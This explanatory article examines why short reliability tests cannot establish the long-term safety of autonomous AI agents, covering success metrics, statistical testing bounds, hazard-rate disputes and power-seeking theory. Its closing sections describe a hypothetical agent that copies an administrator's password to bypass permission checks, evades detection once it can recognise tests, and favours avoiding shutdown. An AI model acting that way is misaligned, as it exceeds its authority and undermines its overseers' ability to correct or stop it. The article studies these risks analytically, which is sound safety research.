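# The long-term safety of autonomous AI systems, and why it is studied less than short-term reliability

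## What a long-horizon safety guarantee claims and what a reliability test measures

An autonomous AI system is safe in the long term if it avoids serious harm for the whole time it acts on its own, which may be weeks, years or longer. Most of these systems are AI agents. An AI agent is a model, usually a language model, inside a harness, which is software that gives the model tools, a memory and a loop in which to act. Such an agent is goal-directed, meaning that it chooses sequences of actions for their outcomes. In the best-known tests, an agent attempts separate tasks that would take a person minutes or hours, starting afresh each time, and the testers count its successes. That count is not enough for someone who wants to leave an agent in charge of something for a year, because some faults grow with operating time and restarting the agent removes them.

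A well-documented case from missile defence long predates AI agents. On 25 February 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track an incoming Scud missile, which hit an army barracks and killed 28 Americans. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US General Accounting Office, traced the failure to the way the battery's computer handled time. Its clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, and the computer lost precision when it converted the count to a real number in 24-bit registers. The error grew in proportion to the time since start-up. After one hour it was 0.0034 seconds, enough to shift the area where the radar next looked for the missile by about 7 metres. The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours. By then the error was 0.3433 seconds and the shift was 687 metres, so the radar looked in the wrong place.

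Restarting the Patriot took 60 to 90 seconds and reset its clock to zero. A tester who ran a thousand one-hour trials, restarting the system before each, would therefore have logged a thousand hours of operation and never seen a shift of more than 7 metres. The designers had expected the Patriot to move often and to operate for only a few hours in one place.

The Army had a warning on 11 February, when it received Israeli data showing a 20 percent shift after eight hours. GAO later extrapolated from this data that the system would lose its target after about 20 hours. Army officials had not calculated this because they assumed that other users did not run their batteries for eight hours at a time. On 21 February they told users that "very long run times" could cause a shift, but did not specify a number of hours. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

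### Reliability and safety

Reliability is how often a system does what its owner asked under stated conditions. Safety is the absence of serious harm, whether or not the system completes the task. For the Patriot, the two were nearly the same because its task was to prevent harm. Most agents have other tasks, which they can complete while still causing serious harm.

Suppose an agent maintains a company's servers for one year. It installs updates, frees disk space, restarts whatever has crashed and answers requests from staff. It keeps its own notes, and nobody ever resets it. A serious violation is an action that causes or risks major harm and that the agent's owner did not authorise. For this agent, that means an irreversible action outside its authority, such as deleting the only copy of the customer records. If it handles 20,000 jobs in the year and gets all but one right, but deletes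 those records in the remaining job, it has a success rate of 99.995 percent and is still unsafe. A timid agent that hands half its jobs back to a technician might be unreliable but safe, because it never touches anything it has no right to touch, at least while the technician keeps up with the work.

In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) write that safety science usually defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to health, property or the environment, always relative to a context of use. They argue that in AI the word has since widened to cover systemic injustice, emotional wellbeing and the risk of human extinction. The notion of a serious violation is much narrower, but it has the advantage that violations can be counted.

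*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) treats safety as part of reliability, alongside consistency, robustness and predictability, and reduces it to one question: "What is the violation probability?" This is a good question however safety is classified, provided that nobody averages the answer with the other scores. The same paper notes that most agent failures are benign and a few are catastrophic, so the average failure is a poor guide to the worst. According to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), every safety-critical branch of engineering sets target probabilities for catastrophic failure. Safety tests in machine learning have mostly measured other things, such as whether a model complies with harmful requests or flatters its user, and these tests do not show what happens when an agent fails at a legitimate task.

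### What a reliability test reports

The simplest result is a success rate, the share of attempts that end well. A business that needs the same job done correctly every day wants something stricter, and *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for agents that deal with customers, introduced a measure called pass^k for the purpose: the chance that all of *k* attempts at a task succeed. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* attempts, the estimate is

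$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

averaged over tasks. An agent that succeeds six times in eight has a success rate of 75 percent on that task, but its pass^2 is 15/28, or 54 percent, its pass^4 is 21 percent and its pass^8 is zero. The older measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. For the same agent and two attempts it is 96 percent.

Models can rank differently depending on whether they must solve a task at least once or on every attempt. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking work, gave models eight attempts at each of 25 tasks. In one setting, a Gemini model solved 19 tasks (76 percent) at least once but none all eight times, while an Opus model solved 17 (68 percent) at least once and six (24 percent) every time. With only 25 tasks, the exact figures deserve little weight, but the second measure clearly rewards consistency in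 a way the first does not.

Even the strict measure rests on an assumption that fails when an agent runs for a long time. The formula treats the attempts as interchangeable. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that this is valid when earlier attempts leave the outside world unchanged for later ones. *Bank-World* likewise requires independent attempts with a fixed configuration before pass^k can be read as a probability. The server agent meets neither condition. By October its notes are longer than they were in January and may record a mistake from March as fact, and its own actions have changed the servers.

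### The 50% time horizon

One widely quoted figure looks as though it might fill this gap. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, publishes the 50% time horizon of new models, and a horizon of several hours sounds like several hours of dependable work. It is not that. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, most of them in software, that take a skilled person anything from one second to 30 hours. They timed people on most of the tasks, ran each model about eight times on each, scored every run as a success or a failure, and fitted the curve

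$$p_{\text{success}} = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big).$$

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and equals one half at zero. The model therefore succeeds half the time when *t* equals *h*, so *h* is called its 50% time horizon. This horizon was about 110 minutes for o3, which OpenAI released in 2025.

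A time horizon measures a model's capability by the difficulty of the work it can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that it is not the length of time an agent can act autonomously; agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Completing many short tasks does not amount to a long horizon either, because a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) adds that a model's horizon does not mean people can delegate all shorter tasks to it, because some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98 percent or more.

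It is uncertain how much the time horizon shrinks when a higher success rate is required. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than at 50%. If the fitted curve held up to 99%, a factor of five at 80% would imply a factor of about 200 at 99%, which would leave o3 with a horizon of half a minute. That figure is an extrapolation from the curve. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, with well under 1% of them faulty.

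The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so the step from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours. METR published its newest capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. The update adds far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. Longer tasks extend the scale, but it still doesn't measure safety, because a run in which the agent gives up and a run in which it wipes a disk both count as failures. A model that can complete a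 useful project that would take a human eight hours may also be able to complete a harmful one of that length.

### What "long-term" can mean

Part of the difficulty is that "long" can mean several things. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) distinguishes a long task, which needs many steps, from a long context, which is how much text a model can take in at once, and a long memory, which is what a system retains between sessions. Safety questions need further distinctions, which the server agent can illustrate.

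A task with many steps may not take long. Moving a database to new hardware, for example, might take several hundred commands but only an hour. A run is one continuous stretch of work from a start to a reset or stop, and for the server agent it lasts the whole year. A deployment is the whole period in which a system is in use, across many runs and updates. If the company replaces the underlying model in June, the deployment continues, but evidence about the old model may not apply to the new one. An agent's planning horizon is how far in the future a consequence can be and still influence the agent's choices. It can differ from the length of the run, since an agent may work for a year while considering only its next command, or make a choice in its first minute to affect an outcome in December. The Patriot, for example, ran for too long but did no planning. Over decades, an AI system may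 help to build, train or instruct its successors, and a claim about safety then has to cover systems that do not yet exist.

Researchers have also often used "long-term" to refer to highly capable future systems. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) divides the field this way. The article appeared in AI Magazine in 2015 and formed the basis of an open letter with over 8,000 signatures. Its short-term list includes economic and legal questions and four kinds of technical work: verification (whether the system meets its formal specification), validity (whether meeting it has unwanted consequences), security and control. The long-term list repeats these four headings for systems that might learn with human-like breadth and surpass people at most cognitive tasks. Only the long-term list includes systems that modify themselves,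 perhaps many times in succession, and systems that resist being shut down because that would keep them from finishing their task.

That division between short-term and long-term safety is based on capability, which is separate from how long a system operates. An agent of ordinary ability counts as a short-term concern even if it runs for a year, during which it may rewrite its own notes and instructions hundreds of times. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) argued that such two-way splits conflate four separate matters: how advanced the systems are, how far off their impacts are, how certain those impacts are, and how extreme they are. They suspected that the split had led researchers to neglect whatever falls between the immediate and the very distant, a range that includes a year of unattended server maintenance.

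### The parts of a guarantee

A long-horizon safety guarantee is a justified claim that serious violations stay below a stated probability for a stated long period. If *T* is the time of the first serious violation, the claim has the form

$$P(T \le \tau \mid S, C) \le \delta.$$

*S* is the system, which for the server agent is a particular model in a particular harness with particular permissions. *C* is the set of conditions, such as what kinds of request arrive, who can send them and how often a person checks the work. The definition of *T* specifies the forbidden outcome, τ is the period (here one year), and δ is the tolerated probability. The remaining part, which is not in the formula, is the grounds for believing that the formula holds.

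Omitting any part of the claim can make it useless. The Army's message of 21 February gave no τ, and *C* included the expectation that a battery would run for only a few hours, which no longer held in Saudi Arabia. Fearnley and Habli stress that there is no universal standard of acceptable risk for setting δ, and that each industry's choice involves a value judgement. The acceptable δ also depends on who is judging the risk. One company might accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious violation per year, but if 1,000 companies run the same agent on those terms, they should expect about one serious violation among them every year.

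A success rate is not a substitute for δ, because it averages over separate attempts and counts every kind of failure, while δ concerns a single kind of failure and accumulates over the whole period.

The grounds for a safety guarantee can be a proof, an argued case or a statistical bound. Russell and colleagues describe a proof about an agent as showing that if the environment satisfies certain assumptions, the agent's behaviour satisfies certain requirements. Such a proof can cover unlimited time, but it fails in practice if the assumptions are false or the requirements are the wrong ones. Their example of a wrong requirement is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, which can dump its container and clean up the same dirt for ever. An argued case, or safety case, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use.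 A statistical bound is a maximum rate of violations, inferred with a stated degree of confidence from the number observed over a given number of hours of operation. Russell and colleagues were doubtful about the bounds that learning theory offers for systems that learn. Most apply to independent samples or to simple agents that observe everything relevant, and even there a meaningful guarantee requires prohibitively large samples.

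## Statistical theory: how much failure-free running a guarantee needs

The best record an agent can have is one with no serious violations, and statistics can put a number on what such a record is worth. Suppose an agent makes *n* independent attempts at a job, each with the same unknown probability *p* of a serious violation. The chance that all *n* attempts pass without one is $(1-p)^n$. When *p* is large this chance is tiny, so a clean record is evidence against large values of *p*. A statistician who wants 95 percent confidence rejects every value of *p* that would produce a clean record less than 5 percent of the time. The largest value left over satisfies

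$$(1-p)^n = 0.05.$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = -2.996$. For small *p*, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a system completes n independent attempts without a violation, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its violation rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The bound is about 1 percent after 300 attempts and 0.1 percent after 3,000. If one of the n attempts is a violation, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

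The server agent runs all year with no separate attempts to count, so the calculation uses operating time. The agent's hazard rate is the chance of a first violation in the next unit of time, given none so far. If the hazard rate is a constant λ, the probability that the agent runs for a period *t* without a violation is $e^{-\lambda t}$. Exposure is the operating time observed, summed over all copies of a system. *E* years of exposure without a violation put an upper bound of about 3/*E* per year on λ.

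Suppose the company wants a 95 percent chance of a year without a serious violation. That requires $e^{-\lambda} \ge 0.95$, or a hazard rate of at most 0.0513 per year. If it also wants 95 percent confidence that the hazard rate is that low, it needs 2.996/0.0513, or about 58, agent-years without a serious violation. A provider that runs 10,000 such agents, and wants a 95 percent chance that none of them commits a violation all year, needs a hazard rate 10,000 times lower and therefore about 584,000 agent-years. Both figures assume that somebody notices every violation. If only half are noticed, the required number of agent-years doubles.

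### Pooling exposure across copies

A thousand copies of an agent can accumulate 58 agent-years in about 21 days, but no single copy will have run for longer than that. The record therefore can't show whether an agent's notes become misleading in the fourth month, or whether a mistake made in January does damage in August. A thousand one-hour trials of the Patriot would have had the same limitation.

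Pooling is therefore legitimate only if the hazard rate does not depend on how long a copy has been running. Without that assumption, a thousand clean runs of 21 days give, by the rule of three, an upper bound of 0.3 percent on each copy's chance of a violation in its first 21 days, but no bound for the other 344 days of the year.

The company can avoid the assumption by treating the whole year as a single attempt. If 59 independent copies each complete a full year without a violation, the company has its guarantee however the hazard rate changed during the year, because 0.95 to the power 59 is just under 0.05. The total exposure is almost the same as before, but the test takes a calendar year, and a test for a ten-year claim takes ten years. Running more copies allows a stricter bound on the risk but does not shorten the test.

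A simulation might compress a year of requests into a few days. This helps if the agent's faults grow with the amount of work it has done rather than with elapsed time, if the simulated year resembles a real one, and if the model does not recognise the test and behave differently. The copies also have to be independent, but they all run the same model. If one misleading security notice reaches all 59, they may all delete the same kind of file, so for that event the 59 copies amount to little more than one trial.

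### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

Engineers faced the problem of how much testing a reliability guarantee needs long before AI agents existed. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours. The expected wait for a single failure is 1.14 million years when testing one copy and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies.

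Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined two possible shortcuts. The first is to extrapolate from the improvement seen as bugs are removed. In one test program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after removing one bug to 0.0008 after removing six. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. The second shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each of three versions fails once in a million executions, and they fail independently, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together much more often than independence would predict. The same doubt applies to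 any plan to have a second AI agent check the first, especially if both run on the same model.

All these figures assume that the probability of failure per input stays constant. Butler and Finelli point out in a footnote that if it varies, the tester would have to estimate a separate probability for each point in the mission, with the system in a state it would have reached by then. They thought this was unrealistic, since even the constant case was infeasible.

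Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a Bayesian route, in which an observer starts with some belief about the hazard rate and revises it as the evidence comes in. They also assume a constant hazard. For an observer who starts with no opinion about its value, the chance that a system with a clean record of length $t_0$ will survive a further period *t* is

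$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

A clean record of any length thus gives even odds of another clean period of the same length. For the server agent, 19 clean agent-years give a 95 percent chance of one more. The classical bound requires 58 because it must guarantee 95 percent survival even at the highest hazard rate the record has not ruled out, while the Bayesian figure averages over all the rates that might be true. Neither method helps much when the target is very demanding. An observer who wants a median life of a million hours, and will test for only a thousand, must more or less believe before the test begins that the system meets the target.

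Such strict targets can be reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini note that a rate of one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a common requirement for civil aircraft, still leaves about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. They advised against depending on software to that extent, and cited UK nuclear industry guidance that did not allow anyone to assume a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 per demand for safety-critical software.

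In 2016, *Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, concluded that test-driving alone could not show autonomous vehicles to be safe. To demonstrate a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles with 95 percent confidence, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article on Engineering.com. The rule of three gives the same figure, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million. Estimating the rate more precisely would take 8.8 billion miles, according to the RAND report, or about 400 years for 100 cars driving day and night.

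In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a thread on a mailing list about system safety, a contributor objected to the use of only 100 cars and calculated that 100,000 cars driving for an hour a day would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The same fleet would cover 275 million miles in about five months. Using a larger fleet is a reasonable answer for cars, because each drive is short and starts in much the same condition as the last. In the same thread, Derek Jones (2025) quotes Strigini's defence of the RAND argument, which includes the condition that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. An agent that keeps its own notes for a year does not meet that condition, because it changes with every job.

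### The dispute over agents' hazard rates

The best available data on whether an agent's hazard rate changes over a task come from METR's time-horizon tests, and researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from them. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that the hazard is constant. Each model would then have a half-life equal to its 50% time horizon, and doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success. Ord's reasoning is that a long task is a chain of subtasks, and failing any one of them means failing the whole task. A constant hazard implies that a model's 80% horizon is 0.32 times its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, METR's estimates were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error.

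People did not fit the pattern. They succeeded at about half the tasks that took 90 minutes, so under a constant hazard they should have succeeded at only 0.4 percent of 12-hour tasks, but their actual rate was above 20 percent. (Ord's text gives 6.25 percent instead of 0.4 percent, but that does not follow from his squaring rule.) Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting their earlier mistakes.

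He gave up the constant hazard in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits the change to Gus Hamilton, who had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve,

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^{\kappa}},$$

where *S*(*t*) is the chance of success at a task of length *t*, *s* sets the scale and κ the shape. If κ is 1, the hazard is constant. It falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1 and rises if κ is above 1. Hamilton's estimates were below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6, while the figure for people was about 0.37.

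The shape makes a large difference far from the 50% horizon. An agent whose 50% horizon is ten hours would succeed at 6 percent of 40-hour tasks with a constant hazard, and at 20 percent with a κ of 0.6. Its 99% horizon would be nearly nine minutes with a constant hazard but only 31 seconds with a κ of 0.6. Ord adds that METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long, so he regards all such figures as deeply uncertain.

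A falling hazard would be good news for anyone who wants to leave an agent running, but the data can show one even if the hazard doesn't fall on any single task. Suppose half the tasks in a test have a constant hazard of 1 percent per minute and the other half have a constant hazard of 20 percent. The average hazard starts at 10.5 percent. After 20 minutes, most attempts at the hard tasks have failed, so nearly all the surviving attempts are at easy tasks and the average has dropped to 1.4 percent. Ord warned of this effect in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

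*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that if all tasks share one hazard shape but some are harder than others, a Weibull fit across tasks gives only a lower limit for the κ within a task. A fitted κ of 0.6 is compatible with a true value of 0.6, 1 or 2, so the hazard within a task may be falling, constant or rising. When Zhao simulated tasks that all had a constant hazard, the fit gave a κ of 0.53.

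Running the same task more than once can separate these cases. For a single task, the chance of succeeding on both of two attempts (pass^2) is the square of the chance of succeeding once, and squaring that chance is equivalent to doubling the hazard accumulated over the task. If the hazard is constant, doubling the task's length also doubles the accumulated hazard, so pass^2 at one hour should equal the single-attempt success rate at two hours. With a rising hazard, the matching task length is shorter (1.4 hours if κ is 2), and with a falling hazard it is longer (about 3.2 hours if κ is 0.6).

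Zhao applied this test to two public releases of METR's records, with about 41,600 runs in the older one and 24,000 in the newer. None of the main analyses showed a falling hazard for any model. When Zhao compared only runs that METR had started at different times, the 95% intervals for the five strongest models in the older release excluded a hazard that was level or falling on average. In the newer release, nine of the ten strongest models gave the same result in the basic analysis, but none did when Zhao kept only the tasks whose length had been measured by timing people.

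These results depend on assumptions that cannot be tested with the data. If repeated runs resemble each other for some incidental reason, such as shared infrastructure, the method will tend to show a rising hazard where there is none. It also treats a one-hour task as the first hour of a two-hour task, but a two-hour task may be harder from the first minute. AI assistants did much of the mathematical derivation, which Zhao reports having checked. The paper's argument that curves across tasks cannot show a falling hazard is much stronger than its evidence for a rising one, because the argument applies a long-established result from demography. Testing whether the hazard rises requires an experiment in which agents attempt the same task at several lengths.

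All of this work counts uncompleted tasks in runs that start afresh, rather than harm, so even perfectly accurate results would leave the server agent's risk in its eleventh month unknown. The hazard rate for serious violations could also move in the opposite direction from the hazard rate for task failure. For example, by March an agent might have notes that make it better at its job but also list the permission checks it can skip.

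*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) measured a hazard directly, step by step within a run. At each of 20 steps, a model could either take a small reward and end the run or wait for a larger one. Of 84,540 runs, 6.2 percent ended with a claim at the first step and 17.6 percent with a claim at some point, so the hazard averaged roughly 0.7 percent for each later step. Because these figures combine eight families of models under 64 conditions, the drop after the first step may again come from mixing. The models also wrote explanations before claiming. Of the explanations for early claims, 43 percent appealed to impulse or craving. For late claims this fell to 16 percent, while 42 percent weighed costs against benefits and 20 percent mentioned fatigue. Taking a reward early is not harmful, and a written explanation need not be the real cause.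 But if late failures generally have different causes from early ones, an early record without failures is weak evidence about what comes later.

### Why a falling hazard rate is not enough

Even a hazard rate that really does fall towards zero may not keep an agent safe. Imagine an agent whose chance of a first violation at step *k* is 1/*k*, from step 2 onwards. At step 1,000 the chance is only 0.1 percent, and it keeps falling. The probability of reaching step *n* without a violation is

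$$\prod_{k=2}^{n}\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)=\frac12\cdot\frac23\cdot\frac34\cdots\frac{n-1}{n}=\frac1n,$$

because each numerator cancels the denominator before it. This tends to zero, so a violation is certain to happen eventually. If the chance at step *k* is 1/*k*² instead, the product is

$$\prod_{k=2}^{n}\left(1-\frac{1}{k^2}\right)=\prod_{k=2}^{n}\frac{(k-1)(k+1)}{k^2}=\frac{n+1}{2n},$$

which tends to one half. This agent has an even chance of never committing a violation, however long it runs.

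As long as no single step makes a violation certain, the probability of never committing a violation is above zero exactly when the hazards add up to a finite number. The sum of 1/*k*² is finite, while the sum of 1/*k* grows without limit. GHOST, an experimental study of agents on long runs, proves a related theorem. A Weibull hazard falls too slowly for its sum to be finite for any κ above zero, so even if Hamilton's estimates applied to serious violations, they would still imply that every agent eventually commits one.

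A guarantee for a limited period requires less. For the server agent, the hazard accumulated over the year has to stay below 0.0513, and a constant hazard meets that condition if it is low enough. But it is hard to know how the hazard behaves beyond the longest run observed. Suppose one agent's hazard at step *k* is always 1/*k*², and another's is the same up to step 1,000 but then stays at one in a million. No test of 1,000 steps can distinguish them. After another million steps, the first agent has a 50 percent chance of never having failed, and the second has an 18 percent chance.

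### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

The rule of three discards information because it records each attempt only as clean or not. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Erik Jones and colleagues, 2025) uses a finer measure, a query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the query produces a particular behaviour. A language model's output is partly random, so the same query can produce a harmful answer one time and a harmless one the next. A query with an elicitation probability of 1 percent will usually look safe in a single trial, but measuring the probability itself, for instance by sampling many answers, shows that the query is dangerous.

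When a model goes into wide use, much of the risk comes from the few worst queries among millions. The method estimates how bad these will be from the worst queries in a much smaller test. It converts each elicitation probability *p* into a score, $-\ln(-\ln p)$, which spreads out the differences between very small probabilities. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for high scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score should fall roughly in a straight line as the score rises. The method fits a line to the highest scores in the test and extends it to the score that only, say, one query in a million would exceed. The forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many queries as were tested, for behaviours including helping with dangerous chemical synthesis and taking power-seeking actions.

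This method improves on counting failures because it can forecast over more queries than were tested, but it can't forecast how the agent will behave after running for longer. It assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the tested ones, and that the straight line continues. For the server agent, the equivalent of a query is a whole situation, made up of a request, the state of the servers and the contents of the notes at that point. A thousand situations sampled in January might support a forecast about a million January situations. But the sample doesn't include situations that can arise only after ten months of accumulated notes, so extending the line doesn't account for them.

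### When the model or its surroundings change

Every bound so far applies to a fixed system under fixed conditions. Suppose the provider of the server agent replaces the underlying model each month. With 10,000 agents, each version gathers about 830 agent-years before it is replaced, far more than 58. But no version runs for more than a month, so there is no evidence about how any version behaves in its second month. The notes carry over from one model to the next. By December, a new model is working from eleven months of notes that other models wrote, a combination that nobody could have tested in January.

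A record of failure-free running may not carry over to an updated system, even when the update is small or only corrects a fault. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that it would for ordinary software, because a correction can introduce a new fault, and they saw no limit to how much worse it might make the system. The only way they could see to gain high confidence in a correction was to run the corrected software for a long time without a failure, which is what the company hoped to avoid by relying on the old record. Retraining a model may alter its behaviour in places unrelated to the fault, so there is even less reason to assume that the old record still applies.

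Conditions can change even if the model doesn't. Littlewood and Strigini observe that an operating system's reliability differs greatly between sites, and that nobody knew how to predict reliability in one environment from tests in another. The server agent might acquire a new group of users, a tool with wider permissions or an attacker who has studied its habits. Attackers are especially hard to account for statistically, because they choose requests for their effect, and a random sample of past requests may contain nothing like them.

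A developer might answer that all its previous updates have been safe. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for the weight of such a record. If a method has succeeded in all *n* of its past applications, and the observer had no prior opinion about it, the expected chance that it succeeds next time is

$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}.$$

After ten safe updates in a row, the expected chance that the next one is safe is thus 11 in 12, and after 18 it is 95 percent. These figures assume that the updates are alike, which is least plausible when the next model is much more capable than the last.

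## Theory of goal-directed agents: why good behaviour in short tests may not carry over

An agent that chooses actions for their outcomes may behave well in a short run and badly in a long one because some actions take time to produce a net benefit. Suppose the server agent can copy an administrator's password, which would let it skip the permission checks that slow it down. Nobody has authorised this, and one mistake made with the password could wipe every machine the company owns. Copying it takes time and effort, which reduces the agent's reward by 10 points, but then adds one point at every later step. If *n* steps remain, the net gain is *n* − 10, so copying the password increases the agent's total reward only if more than 10 steps remain.

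In a 10-step test, nine steps remain after the first. The agent would lose a point by copying the password, so it doesn't copy it. In a 100-step run, 99 steps remain and the agent would gain 89 points by copying the password, so it does. It has the same goal both times and has not tried to deceive anyone. After a million 10-step tests in which the agent never copied the password, a tester could be very confident about the next 10-step test, but the agent would still copy the password at the start of every 100-step run.

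The agent's planning horizon matters as much as the length of the run. Designers often make an agent discount later rewards, so that a reward *k* steps away counts for only $\gamma^k$ of its full value, where the discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. In a run without end, the extra points are then worth

$$\gamma+\gamma^2+\gamma^3+\dots=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

At γ = 0.9 this comes to 9, which is less than the 10 the agent would lose by copying the password, so it never copies it, however long it runs. At γ = 0.99 it comes to 99, and the agent copies the password at once. The agent's choice changes at γ = 10/11, or about 0.91.

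A tester can catch this agent by hiding the length of the run. If the agent thinks there is a probability *q* that the run will last 100 steps rather than 10, its expected gain from copying the password is 99*q* + 9(1 − *q*) − 10, or 90*q* − 1, which is positive when *q* exceeds 1/90. An agent that thinks a long run has even a 2 percent chance will therefore copy the password during a 10-step test, where the tester can see it. This method stops working once the agent can tell tests from real work.

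### Instrumental convergence

The password is useful to an agent that wants to finish jobs quickly. According to the instrumental-convergence argument, things like it are useful to agents with almost any goal. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain drives, such as a drive to improve themselves, unless their designers explicitly counteract those drives. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later listed five things that most agents would want: their own survival, the preservation of their current goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. An agent that calculates digits of π and an agent that runs a shop can both do more if nobody switches them off.

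Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned part of this argument into theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They worked with Markov decision processes, which have a set of states, actions that move the agent between them, and a reward for being in each state. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions so that the agent collects as much reward as possible.

To see how the proofs work, suppose an agent must choose one of four states, shutdown or one of three rooms, and stay there for ever. Four different rewards can be assigned to these states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in six of them, so the optimal policy avoids shutdown in the other 18, or three-quarters. The general proof starts with any assignment that makes shutdown the best choice and swaps shutdown's reward with that of one of the rooms, which makes that room the best choice. Each assignment that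 makes shutdown best can therefore be paired with one that makes avoiding it best, so optimal policies avoid shutdown in at least half of all cases. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raised the figure from a half to three-quarters for a toy environment from the earlier paper.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it for a state *s* as

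$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big].$$

Here $V^*_R$ is the largest total discounted reward the agent can collect from *s* onwards if the rewards are *R*, and the expectation averages over possible rewards. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the reward for the starting state, which the agent can't influence, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average reward of the only state available to the agent. A room in which the agent can either stay or move permanently to a second room has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such random numbers.

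The discount factor γ sets how far ahead the agent plans. At γ = 0 the agent considers only the next state, so a door that leads to many rooms is no better than a door that leads to one. The theorem that applies to the widest range of environments covers the other extreme, agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time. Turner and colleagues also prove results for every value of γ, but these require symmetries that few environments have.

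The theorems cover optimal policies in finite environments that the agent fully observes. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that trained policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments, and that designers try to choose good rewards, while the proofs count every rearrangement of the rewards equally. They prove that optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown, but only conjecture that such policies would also gather resources at other agents' expense.

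### Objections to instrumental convergence

Power can be useful to an agent that never tries to get it. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow points out that being a billionaire would help him pursue his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because it would take time and he might fail. Similarly, the password is useful in a 10-step run but not worth getting. Gallow also imagines a superintelligent agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Developing technology or hoarding resources first would be irrational for this agent because it would delay the delivery.

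Gallow then asks what a perfectly rational agent would do if its desires were chosen at random. He finds that it would tend to prefer choices that leave less to chance, choices that preserve its desires, and choices that give it more options later. He finds no general bias towards survival, resources or the other items on Bostrom's list, and concludes that the three biases support predictions of catastrophe weakly at best. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the bias towards preserving desires, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

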